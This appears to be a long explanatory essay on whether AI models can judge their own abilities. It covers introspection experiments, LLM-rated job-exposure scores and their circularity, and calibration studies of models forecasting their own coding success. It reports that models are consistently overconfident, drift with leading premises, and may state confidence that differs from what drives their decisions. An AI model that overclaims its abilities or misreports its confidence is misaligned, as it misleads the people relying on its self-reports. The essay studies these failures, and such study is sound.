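A model's input includes its own earlier replies in the conversation. If it has already agreed that AI can do most of a teacher's job, a consistent next reply will build on that agreement. Banerjee's leading questions drew modest answers from ChatGPT, but a salesman's questions might lead it to make exaggerated claims about its abilities.

OpenAI tries to counter this in its rules. It wants the model to act as a "firm sounding board" when people ask for criticism, and to correct a user who assumes the Earth is flat. In the August 2026 revision, it also clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Since you can do everything a paralegal does, how should I reorganise my law office?" contains such a premise, and a model that plans the reorganisation without addressing that premise implicitly accepts that it can do everything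 a paralegal does.

Context and wording can affect how models answer factual questions. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes an experiment on models from 2025 and earlier in which researchers told models that an earlier multiple-choice answer was wrong and asked them to choose again. Adding firmer instructions to choose a *different* answer raised the rate of changed answers by 3.0 percent on one set of questions and 4.4 percent on another. In a separate experiment, models sometimes changed an answer when only the setting of the question changed, and did so more often when they had been uncertain at first. If self-assessments behave the same way, a model that is uncertain whether it can replace teachers should be especially easy to sway.

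ChatGPT may drop part of the history when a chat becomes too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which part. A statement about the chatbot's limitations from the start of the chat can therefore disappear from the model's input.

The model can also change in the middle of a chat. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing acute distress, to a different model. Someone who asked whether ChatGPT could replace her therapist, then asked again while in distress, might therefore have received answers from two different models.

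### Testing whether a model can look inward

The rules on uncertainty in OpenAI's Model Spec assume that a model can tell what it knows. One pair of examples involves a hash, a string of characters that a formula computes from a piece of text. If a user asks for the hash of "hello", the model should give it, because that hash appears all over the web and the model has probably memorised it. If the user asks for the hash of "gremlin" instead, the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. The two requests look almost identical, so the model can follow the rule only if it can tell which answer it has memorised.

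Such an ability would be a simple form of introspection, meaning access to facts about itself that an outside observer with the same text would lack. Asking a model whether it can introspect is a poor test, because training has made it good at producing plausible text about anything, including itself. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* therefore examines models' behavior instead.

The Delegate Game starts by putting every question to the model and recording which ones it gets right. The model is then given a teammate and shown how the teammate did on a separate batch of questions. For each question in the game itself, the model can answer or hand the question over, and its goal is to get as many correct answers as possible for the team. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it got wrong in the first round.

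The researchers scored this with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $a$ be the number of questions the model kept and had originally got right, $b$ those it kept and had got wrong, $c$ those it handed over and had got right, and $d$ those it handed over and had got wrong:

$$\text{score} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one whose choices are unrelated to which questions it can answer scores 0. The best score in the study was 0.32. For example, if a model can answer 50 of 100 questions and hands over 50, a score of 0.32 means it keeps 33 of the questions it can answer and 17 of those it can't. Choosing at random, it would keep about 25 of each.

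Even this result might reflect surface features of the questions rather than introspection. Long questions may be harder, for example, and a model can detect length without knowing anything about itself. The researchers used a regression to control for several such features. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, still showed a significant link on all four question sets between which questions they had known the answers to and which they chose to answer. The researchers accept that cues they didn't think of could explain some of the remaining link. A stricter check would have a second model predict the first one's mistakes from the questions alone. If it predicted them as well as the first model did, there would be no evidence that the first had special access to its own knowledge.

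The game also distinguished a model's ability to sense uncertainty from its ability to act on it. Grok-3 had one of the more reliable signals of uncertainty but handed over too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept too many. A model can thus overclaim because it answers when its confidence is too low, even if it has some sense of which questions are hard. Claude models did better than their size and age would suggest and Gemini models did worse, which led the researchers to suspect that the later stages of training can strengthen or weaken this self-knowledge.

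Their Second Chance Game tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model saw a question it had answered before, without its old answer, and was told (truthfully or not) that the old answer was wrong. To avoid repeating itself, it would have to work out what it would normally say and choose something else. Since some answers change anyway when the wording does, the researchers ran a comparison in which they told the model only that its answer had been lost in transmission. They then calculated

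$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{change rate in the game} - \text{change rate in the comparison}}{100\% - \text{change rate in the comparison}}$$

Several models had a positive lift, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. But a model could also change its answer more often by choosing more randomly, without predicting its own answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 became less certain in the game, as they would if they used that strategy. The researchers conclude that the models had limited success, and that all but one may have been compensating for an inability to predict themselves.

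A future model with a perfect score of 1 in the Delegate Game could predict whether each of its answers was likely to be right. That would help it explain fractions, because it could warn a pupil when it was unsure of a step. But that ability would not be enough to predict whether it could run a classroom. A trainee teacher can often tell whether she knows the capital of Mongolia, but she has to try teaching to find out whether she can keep thirty fourteen-year-olds working, because that also depends on the pupils, the room and the school.

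A chatbot is worse placed than a trainee teacher to assess its own abilities, since in many products it doesn't remember how yesterday's lesson went. To judge whether it could do a whole job, it needs results from trials of the actual product. A school could read those results without needing the chatbot's opinion of them.

### Favouring AI and overrating oneself

Trabelsi and colleagues ran three experiments on 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to test whether the models think too highly of AI in general. If they do, they might also think too highly of themselves.

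In the first experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues wrote 20 questions asking for advice about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, each in five wordings, and had the models list their top five recommendations. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of fields to study or start-ups to found, but in only 41 percent of the investment lists. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear. They also acknowledge that words like "top" and "right now", which they used heavily in their questions, make models recommend AI more often.

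The system prompt in this experiment didn't tell the models they were AI assistants. This counts slightly against one explanation the researchers suggest, that models favour AI because their instructions give them an AI identity. However, a model could have picked up that identity in training.

The second experiment used salaries. From American government records of visa applications, the researchers took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by year, occupation, state, industry, hours and wage level. The models overestimated pay for the AI jobs by 11.0 percent on average and for the others by 3.5 percent. For 495 matched pairs, the researchers then swapped the job titles and left every other detail alone. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2 percent. The AI jobs in those pairs really did have higher recorded pay, but only by 2.7 percent, so the models exaggerated the difference:

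$$\frac{1.1017}{1.0266} \approx 1.073$$

That is an excess of about 7 percent. All 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more than the others.

The swap is good evidence that the job title itself changes the estimate, but it is less clear how much of the change is a mistake. The recorded figure is the "prevailing wage", the standard rate for a type of work in an area, not what the employer pays. Because the researchers matched jobs on occupation, state and wage level, two matched jobs would tend to have similar prevailing wages even if employers paid AI specialists well above the standard rate. Some of the models' supposed exaggeration could therefore be accurate. The researchers note that they can't tell from the swap what a job would have paid under its new title.

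The third experiment compared AI degree programmes with neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity, to rule out a general bias towards technology. Models estimated how many degrees and other credentials each programme awarded in a year, and overestimated AI programmes by 28 percent more than the others. All 11 models showed this difference, but its size is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 to 46 percent, and the figure fell to 15 percent among programmes with a record from the previous year. About a third of the true counts were zero, so the researchers had to add one to every count before taking ratios, which makes a small error on a tiny programme look large.

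None of this shows that models overrate themselves. The salary experiment covered jobs done by people, so a model that overestimates a machine-learning engineer's pay is overvaluing a human who builds AI, which doesn't tell us how it would rate AI's ability to do that job or any other. A model that predicted AI would soon replace engineers might reasonably give a lower figure. Similarly, a model could advise a student to study AI and still rate today's chatbots as poor teachers. The low trust in "an LLM agent" in Bo and colleagues' 2024 tests also suggests that a favourable view of AI as a field needn't extend to language models.

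The title swap could be adapted to test self-assessment. A researcher would describe a batch of essays and a marking scheme to a model, then ask how closely its marks would agree with an experienced teacher's. Using the same description, the researcher would ask the model the same question about a rival model and a newly qualified teacher, then have all three mark the essays. If the model overestimated its own agreement with the experienced teacher more than the others', that would be evidence of overclaiming about itself. If it overestimated both models equally but not the new teacher, it would be favouring AI in general.

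## Asking models to rate jobs task by task

A chatbot's verdict on a whole profession is hard to check, so economists instead ask a language model whether AI would speed up each of a job's tasks. They combine the answers into an exposure score, the share of the job's tasks that AI could speed up by a set amount. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, most of the headline-making studies of AI and jobs rely on a single set of these scores, produced by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

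### How GPT-4 scored American jobs

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, created the scores. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that covers 1,016 occupations, and wrote a rubric with three main categories:

- E0 (no exposure): a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
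- E1 (direct exposure): a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, without loss of quality.
- E2: a chatbot alone couldn't halve the time, but extra software built on a language model could.

The researchers labelled a large sample themselves, and people who had reviewed the output of GPT models for OpenAI labelled more. GPT-4 labelled every task, following a slightly different version of the instructions. Each occupation then got three scores:

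$$\alpha = E1 \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2 \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks in each category, with core tasks counting double. The 0.5 allows for the extra investment that new software needs. Using human labels, the average occupation scored 14 percent on α, 30 percent on β and 46 percent on ζ. Using GPT-4's labels, it scored 14, 34 and 55 percent. The average therefore depends far more on how much credit additional software gets than on whether a person or GPT-4 did the rating.

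The similar averages hide a lot of disagreement about individual tasks. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, which sounds high. But GPT-4 put 14 percent of tasks in that category and the humans put 15 percent there, so two raters choosing tasks at random at those rates would agree about 75 percent of the time:

$$0.14 \times 0.15 + 0.86 \times 0.85 \approx 0.75$$

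The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22. These figures imply that the humans agreed with GPT-4 on roughly a third of the tasks it labeled directly exposed. Agreement was higher on β, with a correlation of 0.59, and higher still on whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel. The researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its labels closer to human ones, which accounts for some of this agreement.

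Eloundou and colleagues present the human ratings as their main results and say that neither these nor GPT-4's ratings are the definitive truth. Not all later work has been as cautious. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models and leaves out the human ones, although it warns that the scores don't record anyone completing tasks with AI. The AI company Cohere (2026) traced the use of the scores in policy analysis and argues that their limits (particular AI systems, one list of occupations, one moment in time) compound along the way.

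### A self-assessment, but not of replacement

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) describes the method as using language models to "self-assess" occupational exposure. That description is fair but a little loose, because the 2023 rubric had GPT-4 rate models like those then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the older, weaker GPT-3.5 family. A later model that follows the same rubric is also rating a type of tool rather than itself. An exposure score is therefore closest to an answer about "AI in general", and a school can't read it as a claim about the particular product it wants to buy.

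A high score also doesn't mean that AI can replace anyone. Suppose AI halves the time a teacher needs for half of her tasks, and all her tasks take equally long. Her job scores 50 percent on α, but the school saves only a quarter of her time, and she still does every task. The school might use that time to make classes smaller, or employ three teachers instead of four. The score is the same in both cases, and Eloundou and colleagues say that exposure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

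Combining the task ratings into one score for the whole job also causes problems. Barbers had fairly high exposure in the 2023 data, which the researchers attribute to not weighting tasks by their importance to the job. Presumably the score gave too much weight to a barber's paperwork and too little to cutting hair.

Some of the labels mix up ability with permission. Humans and GPT-4 tended to get stuck on tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* complains that exposure scores ignore liability, compliance and physical safety, all of which slow down replacement. (Its own alternative scores also come from a group of language models.)

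Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares the β scores with how people actually use Claude. The β scores suggest that language models could be used for 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics. Anthropic's own measure counts a task only if people use Claude for it enough at work, and gives half weight to tasks where Claude assists rather than automates. Even this measure covers only use, and an employer may use Claude heavily without cutting any jobs.

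### The same tasks with different models

Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, using the same rubric and tasks. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57 percent.

Published accounts disagree on what the range of 14 to 51 percent measures. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, depending on the model. A separate figure, the share of occupations at high risk, runs from 3 to 51 percent. But in IZA World of Labor, Yin herself gives 14 to 51 percent as the share of occupations with high exposure, and the Financial Times also treats the range as a share of at-risk jobs. Northwestern's version is probably right, because the working paper's abstract refers to mean exposure and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6. The difference matters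 most at the low end, where "14 percent of jobs are at risk" would overstate the lowest model estimate, 3 percent, almost fivefold.

Models can give the same occupation very different ratings. GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent, the Financial Times reports. Claude also rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, and were closer for physical jobs, according to Mint's *Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which jobs are most exposed*.

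The Financial Times suggests that the models' scores differ because they interpret the question differently. Claude rated everyone from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors as highly exposed, expressing confidence that AI tools can manage people, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. The difference may depend on whether managing people is taken to mean drawing up a shift rota or getting tired people to follow it. Progress in what models can do could explain why GPT-5's scores were about twice GPT-4's on average, but it doesn't explain Gemini 2.5's figure of less than 15 percent, since that model is also much newer than GPT-4.

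Earlier models had the same problem. *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) compared ratings by human experts with those by GPT-4 and two Chinese models, GLM and InternLM. The experts gave aircraft and marine technicians a score of 0.37, while GPT-4 gave them 0.09, InternLM 0.14 and GLM 0.62, about seven times GPT-4's score.

### Nine models rate British jobs

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), a British study since extended to models released in 2026, is the most thorough test of how much ratings depend on which model gives them. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and the GLM family rated 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or solving problems. They rated each activity in 25 groups of occupations, which makes 1,100 combinations.

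They changed the 2023 rubric in several ways. The threshold was a 25 percent saving of time instead of 50 percent. Each model also had to spread a probability over four categories instead of choosing one. (The fourth, E3, covers image recognition. Eloundou and colleagues had labelled it separately too, but merged it with E2 in their analysis.) Finally, the researchers weighted every activity by how important workers said it was in their own jobs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a worker's job, the share falling in category $e$ is

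$$E_e = \frac{\sum_k P_{e,k} \, I_k}{\sum_k I_k}$$

where $P_{e,k}$ is the probability that activity $k$ belongs in category $e$ and $I_k$ is its importance. The exposure score is then

$$G = E_1 + 0.5\,(E_2 + E_3)$$

An invented teaching job with three activities shows how this works:

| Activity | Importance | Probability of E1 | Probability of E2 or E3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing lesson materials | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
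| Managing a class | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Keeping records | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

$$G = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = \frac{1.1}{2.5} = 0.44$$

A second rater that scores every activity 0.1 higher gives this job 0.54. If "highly exposed" means a score above 0.5, the job now counts as highly exposed, though the job itself hasn't changed. If the second rater also scores every activity in the other jobs 0.1 higher, the ranking of the jobs stays the same.

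Mean exposure scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across the nine models, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. The rankings varied much less, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models. Every model ranked physical strength and physical stamina as the lowest two of the 44 activities. Changing the threshold for time saved had a similar effect to changing the model. Raising it from 25 to 50 percent cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29 to 4 percent, but the new ranking of jobs still correlated with the old one at about 0.9.

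Henseke and colleagues also varied one factor at a time and measured how well a single rating reproduced the order of the 1,100 combinations, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Repeating the same question to the same model gave 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Small changes in wording gave about 0.85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Switching between versions of OpenAI's models gave 0.84, and switching between Google's gave 0.75, about the same as switching between companies. A user who asks one chatbot several times may therefore be reassured by similar answers, even though its next version would answer differently.

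### Why the British rankings agree better

Yin told Northwestern that the rankings in her study "barely correlate with each other". One likely reason is that her models had to choose a single category. If one model estimates a 51 percent chance that a task is directly exposed and another estimates 49 percent, they may choose opposite labels even though their estimates differ by only two percentage points.

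Henseke and colleagues gave the original single-category rubric to a model that had already rated the same combinations with probabilities. Agreement between its two sets of ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models. The single-category ratings were also worse at predicting which workers reported using AI. The original rubric's stricter threshold can't explain much of the difference, because raising the threshold alone barely changed the ranking.

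The British activities are also much broader than the American tasks. Agreeing that writing is more exposed than lifting is easier than agreeing on how to rank 19,265 specific duties. The choice of models probably matters too. Claude 4.5 gave the highest scores in Yin's comparison, and none of the nine models in the British study is a Claude model. Nobody seems to have run both methods with the same models, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

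### When the rater changes the finding

Economists mostly want exposure scores so they can estimate AI's effect on employment. A common method is to compare how employment changed, once chatbots arrived, in places with many exposed jobs and places with few. When Yin and colleagues did this for American counties, changing the model that supplied the scores turned the estimated effect from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold.

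The change of sign is easy to exaggerate. IZA World of Labor says that one model's scores predicted employment gains, but that estimate was not statistically significant, so it is compatible with no effect. The practical problem is that a researcher using only Claude's scores would report a significant loss of employment, as Mint recounts, while one using only GPT-5's or Gemini's would report no significant link.

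Some findings barely change with the model that does the rating. In British data, the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed after 2022, and Henseke and colleagues estimated the narrowing at 1.8 to 2.2 percent of hourly pay across all nine models. However, the gap had begun to narrow before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the cause.

Their results for job adverts were less robust. With all nine sets of scores, new adverts fell in exposed occupations relative to others. But exposed jobs also tend to be ones people can do from home (the correlation is 0.82), and remote work changed sharply in those years. Once the researchers allowed for this, seven models' scores gave a significant rise in adverts and two gave a very small fall. When exposure is so hard to separate from another factor, small differences between raters can decide the result. Rai (2026) makes a related criticism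 in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, arguing that the GPT-4 scores largely measure how much thinking a job involves.

Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, try to repair the estimates instead of choosing a rater. Across six exposure measures, they found that the estimated link with employment differed by a factor of eleven. They treat each measure as a distorted reading of one true exposure. In simplified form, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be averages of two separate groups of measures, which respond to true exposure with unknown strengths $c_1$ and $c_2$. Let $Y$ be employment and $\theta$ the link between true exposure and employment. If true exposure has a variance of 1,

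$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y, X_1) \times \text{Cov}(Y, X_2)}{\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2)} = \frac{\theta c_1 \times \theta c_2}{c_1 c_2} = \theta^2$$

The unknown strengths cancel, so the researchers can estimate the size of the link without knowing which measure gives higher scores. The full method also allows for each measure stretching some parts of the scale more than others, which adds uncertainty of only about 1 percent of the estimate.

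This works only if the errors in the different measures are unrelated. Four of the five measures that Ogut and Yin keep come from language models, which may well share mistakes. Shared mistakes would inflate the denominator. If they added a quarter to it and were unrelated to employment, the estimate would be about 11 percent too small, far more than the 1 percent above.

### The circularity objection

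Northwestern quotes Yin and her co-authors as saying "The approach is circular", because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. One can check a faulty thermometer against another, but if all language models learned about AI from much the same articles, comparing them with each other won't reveal what those articles got wrong.

Henseke and colleagues put the objection into an equation. For a combination $c$ of activity and occupation, the rating from model $r$ is

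$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

The first term, $G_c^*$, is the true exposure. The last two are errors specific to each model, one systematic and one erratic, and averaging over many models shrinks both. The term $b_c$ is an error common to all the models, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The average of the nine British raters has a reliability of 0.96, but it would have the same reliability if all nine had been influenced by the same exaggerated claims about AI. Models tend to favour AI in other kinds of question, which makes a shared error more plausible but doesn't show that one exists here.

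Mint also reports evidence from Yin and colleagues of a feedback loop, in which occupations that already use AI heavily produce more text about AI, and newer models learn from this text and may rate those occupations higher. A high score for financial analysts could then partly reflect how many of them already use AI rather than what AI could do for them.

Human ratings offer a partial check. The British ratings correlate at 0.758 with the 2023 scores from people and at 0.753 with those from GPT-4. If the models shared a bias that people lack, the British ratings would probably match GPT-4's more closely. The check can't detect beliefs that people and models share, and the 2023 human raters were not a random sample. They included OpenAI's own researchers, and Eloundou and colleagues concede that the group wasn't drawn from a wide range of occupations.

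### Useful rankings and better evidence

The main reply to the objection is that the scores help predict which workers use AI. Henseke and colleagues compared the scores with British workers' self-reported AI use. A worker who uses AI has a higher score than one who doesn't about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, predicted AI use rose from 31 to 47 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs and stayed below 10 percent in the least exposed fifth. The scores had no clear link with the use of automated machinery, which is reassuring because language models have little to do with such machinery.

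Data on Claude's use show the same pattern. Tasks scored as fully exposed in 2023 make up 68 percent of the use Anthropic observed, and tasks scored as having no exposure make up 3 percent. The 2023 raters judged only about 15 percent of tasks to be directly exposed, so use is heavily concentrated where they expected it.

These are good reasons to trust the rough order of jobs, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots' ability. People take a task to a chatbot when they believe it can help, and that belief may come from the same articles that shaped the ratings. A worker who has read that AI solves problems may also be more likely to call her problem-solving software AI. Henseke and colleagues tested part of this by controlling for the other digital tools each worker used, and about two-thirds of the link with AI use remained.

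The ranking of jobs is also of limited use to someone choosing a career. A student who learns that teaching is more exposed than bricklaying still doesn't know whether AI will speed up a tenth of a teacher's work or half of it. Yin still considers the scores useful as a sign of where the technology is advancing fastest, but wants researchers to publish the range across several models instead of a single number. A range would show the student how widely the models' scores vary, but it would not correct an error they all share.

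Another proposal is to have a search system find research and news reports on what current AI has done on each task, and to require the model to base its label on those sources instead of on what it already absorbed about AI. A reader could then open the sources behind the label for marking essays, for example, and check whether anyone had compared the AI's marks with a teacher's. If the search returned only product announcements, the label would be no better than before, and if a chatbot had written those announcements, it would be just as circular.

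Records of actual use are another option, but they are biased because the people who use a given chatbot don't represent the whole workforce. Northwestern reports that the choice of which platform's records to use can shift estimates of the effect on employment by 42 to 93 percent. The records also show only what people tried and not whether it worked, so they can't replace tests in which a model does the job's tasks and somebody marks the results.

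## Asking models to predict their own success

Researchers can check a model's self-assessment directly by comparing its in-advance confidence, meaning the probability of success it states before attempting a task, with the result. Most of these experiments use programming tasks, because a computer can mark code by running it. The researchers ask the model about individual tasks, not about whether it could replace a programmer.

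### How to score a forecast

Suppose a model predicts its chances on five tasks and then attempts them, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the success rate. The model's predictions average 76% and it completes 40% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 36 percentage points.

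This figure can hide large errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel out forecasts that are too low. Imagine a model that gives itself a 90 percent chance on half its tasks and a 10 percent chance on the rest, then completes half of each. Its overconfidence is zero, although its forecasts are 40 points out. To catch this, researchers use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups of similar values and average the gaps without regard to direction:

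$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, with an average prediction of $\bar{p}_b$ and a success rate of $\bar{y}_b$. The imaginary model has an ECE of 0.4. Overconfidence and ECE both measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted event happens.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and its outcome. Zero is perfect. For the five tasks it is

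$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.6^2}{5} = 0.308$$

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The two successes and three failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher prediction in five pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

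If the model had predicted 0.4 every time, its overconfidence would have been zero and its Brier score would have improved to 0.24, but its AUROC would have dropped to 0.5. The constant forecast would give a head teacher a better estimate of how many essays a chatbot will mark badly, but the original, overconfident forecasts would help her far more in choosing which essays to check herself.

As with the Delegate Game, a high AUROC may only mean that a model recognises tasks anybody would find hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which studies the forecasts agents make at each step of a task, warns that a single pooled score mixes an agent's foresight with the difficulty of the task.

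### Coding tasks and one-dollar contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve a task in one attempt, and separately had it write the code. They warned the models that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake.

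Every model still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most could discriminate better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at forecasting, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose and discrimination seemed to improve. (Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.)

The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning, the private working that many newer models do before they reply, because a model could otherwise have solved the task first and then reported the result as a prediction. This made the forecasts genuine, but it also removed the step that might have helped the models most.

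Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. The model stated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned \$1 and a wrong one lost \$1, and all earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation. The researchers drew half the tasks from a pool that every model could solve and half from a pool that none could, so accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would have averaged 50 cents a contract.

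The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most, and their profits rose substantially between the first contract and the ninth. By the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnets, did worse than all of them. Every model stayed overconfident, even though they were all instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

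The models that learned became more selective, but most became only slightly better at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 didn't improve at this at all. A model that accepts every contract gains nothing from being able to tell these tasks apart, because it never acts on that ability. When it starts declining the contracts it is least sure of, the same weak ability raises its earnings.

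### Whether the stated number is the real one

The contracts are also relevant to honesty because they allow a comparison between a model's stated chance of success and its actions. Barkan and colleagues found that each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated probability of success was above a certain threshold and declined them when it was below. They conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on overestimates of their chances.

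With equal stakes, a model that cared only about average profit would accept anything above 50 percent. The models held out for more, which the researchers interpret as dislike of risk. If a model's threshold is $p$, it must weigh a one-dollar loss more heavily than a one-dollar gain by a factor of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a threshold of 80 percent, for example, losing a dollar would count four times as much as winning one.

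Another possible explanation is that a model reports 80 percent confidence but acts on an estimate closer to 50 percent. If it inflated its numbers by a steady amount, it would still follow a consistent threshold, and the inflation would look like caution in the calculation above. The researchers concede that stated confidence may differ from whatever drives the decisions, but reply that it predicts those decisions well. A steadily inflated number would predict them just as well. Some models cut their acceptance rate sharply while their stated confidence barely moved, which fits either explanation. A cautious model would only be mistaken about its ability, whereas an inflating model's stated confidence would contradict its own behaviour.

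### Confidence during longer work

For the last experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix by reading files, editing code and running commands. They ran 499 of the tasks with ten OpenAI and Claude models and asked for a new forecast after every action, up to 70 times per task. They told the models that accurate forecasts mattered, not success at the task.

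The models' forecasts mostly did not improve as they learned more about a problem. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to solve, which was useful, but then slowly grew confident on tasks they failed too. Models with reasoning switched on did not forecast any better than the rest.

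Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions average 107 changed lines across about four files. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One copy of each model did the work and another estimated the chance of success. The second copy was therefore judging a system like itself, with no memory of having found the work difficult.

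The estimating copy gave its forecast at different stages. Before the work began it could read the code but not run it. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). In a variant of the review, the researchers instructed it to look for bugs before it gave a number. The average forecasts, next to the actual success rates, were roughly:

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before work | Forecast after review | Forecast after bug hunt |
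|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Reviewing the finished work didn't help the models tell good patches from bad ones. AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after the review for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, for instance), though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. The researchers suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was. In one case, the model forecast a 45 percent chance of success because the task depended on an exact setting it had no way to look up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed.

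All three models' forecasts had worse Brier scores than they would have had if each model had simply predicted its average success rate for every task. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeds 35 percent of the time, so predicting 35 percent every time would score 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23 (lower is better). Its best score was 0.31. Gemini did worse than its equivalent constant guess by a wide margin.

### Asking for bugs

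Telling the models to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three. In one task, the reviewer without this instruction approved a small, sensible-looking patch with 85 percent confidence, but the patch failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had only 25 percent confidence in it, having found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

The benefit differed between models, however. GPT lowered its forecasts by almost the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so a user could get that effect by subtracting a fixed number from its forecasts. Claude lowered its forecasts by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini by 5 and 18, so both seem to have found real faults. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57, but neither improvement was statistically significant.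 The bug hunt also cost about twice as much as an ordinary review.

A second opinion from another company's model would have been misleading before the work began. At that point, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87 percent of tasks, and they were right on only 13 percent of those. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44 percent of tasks and were right on 38 percent of those.

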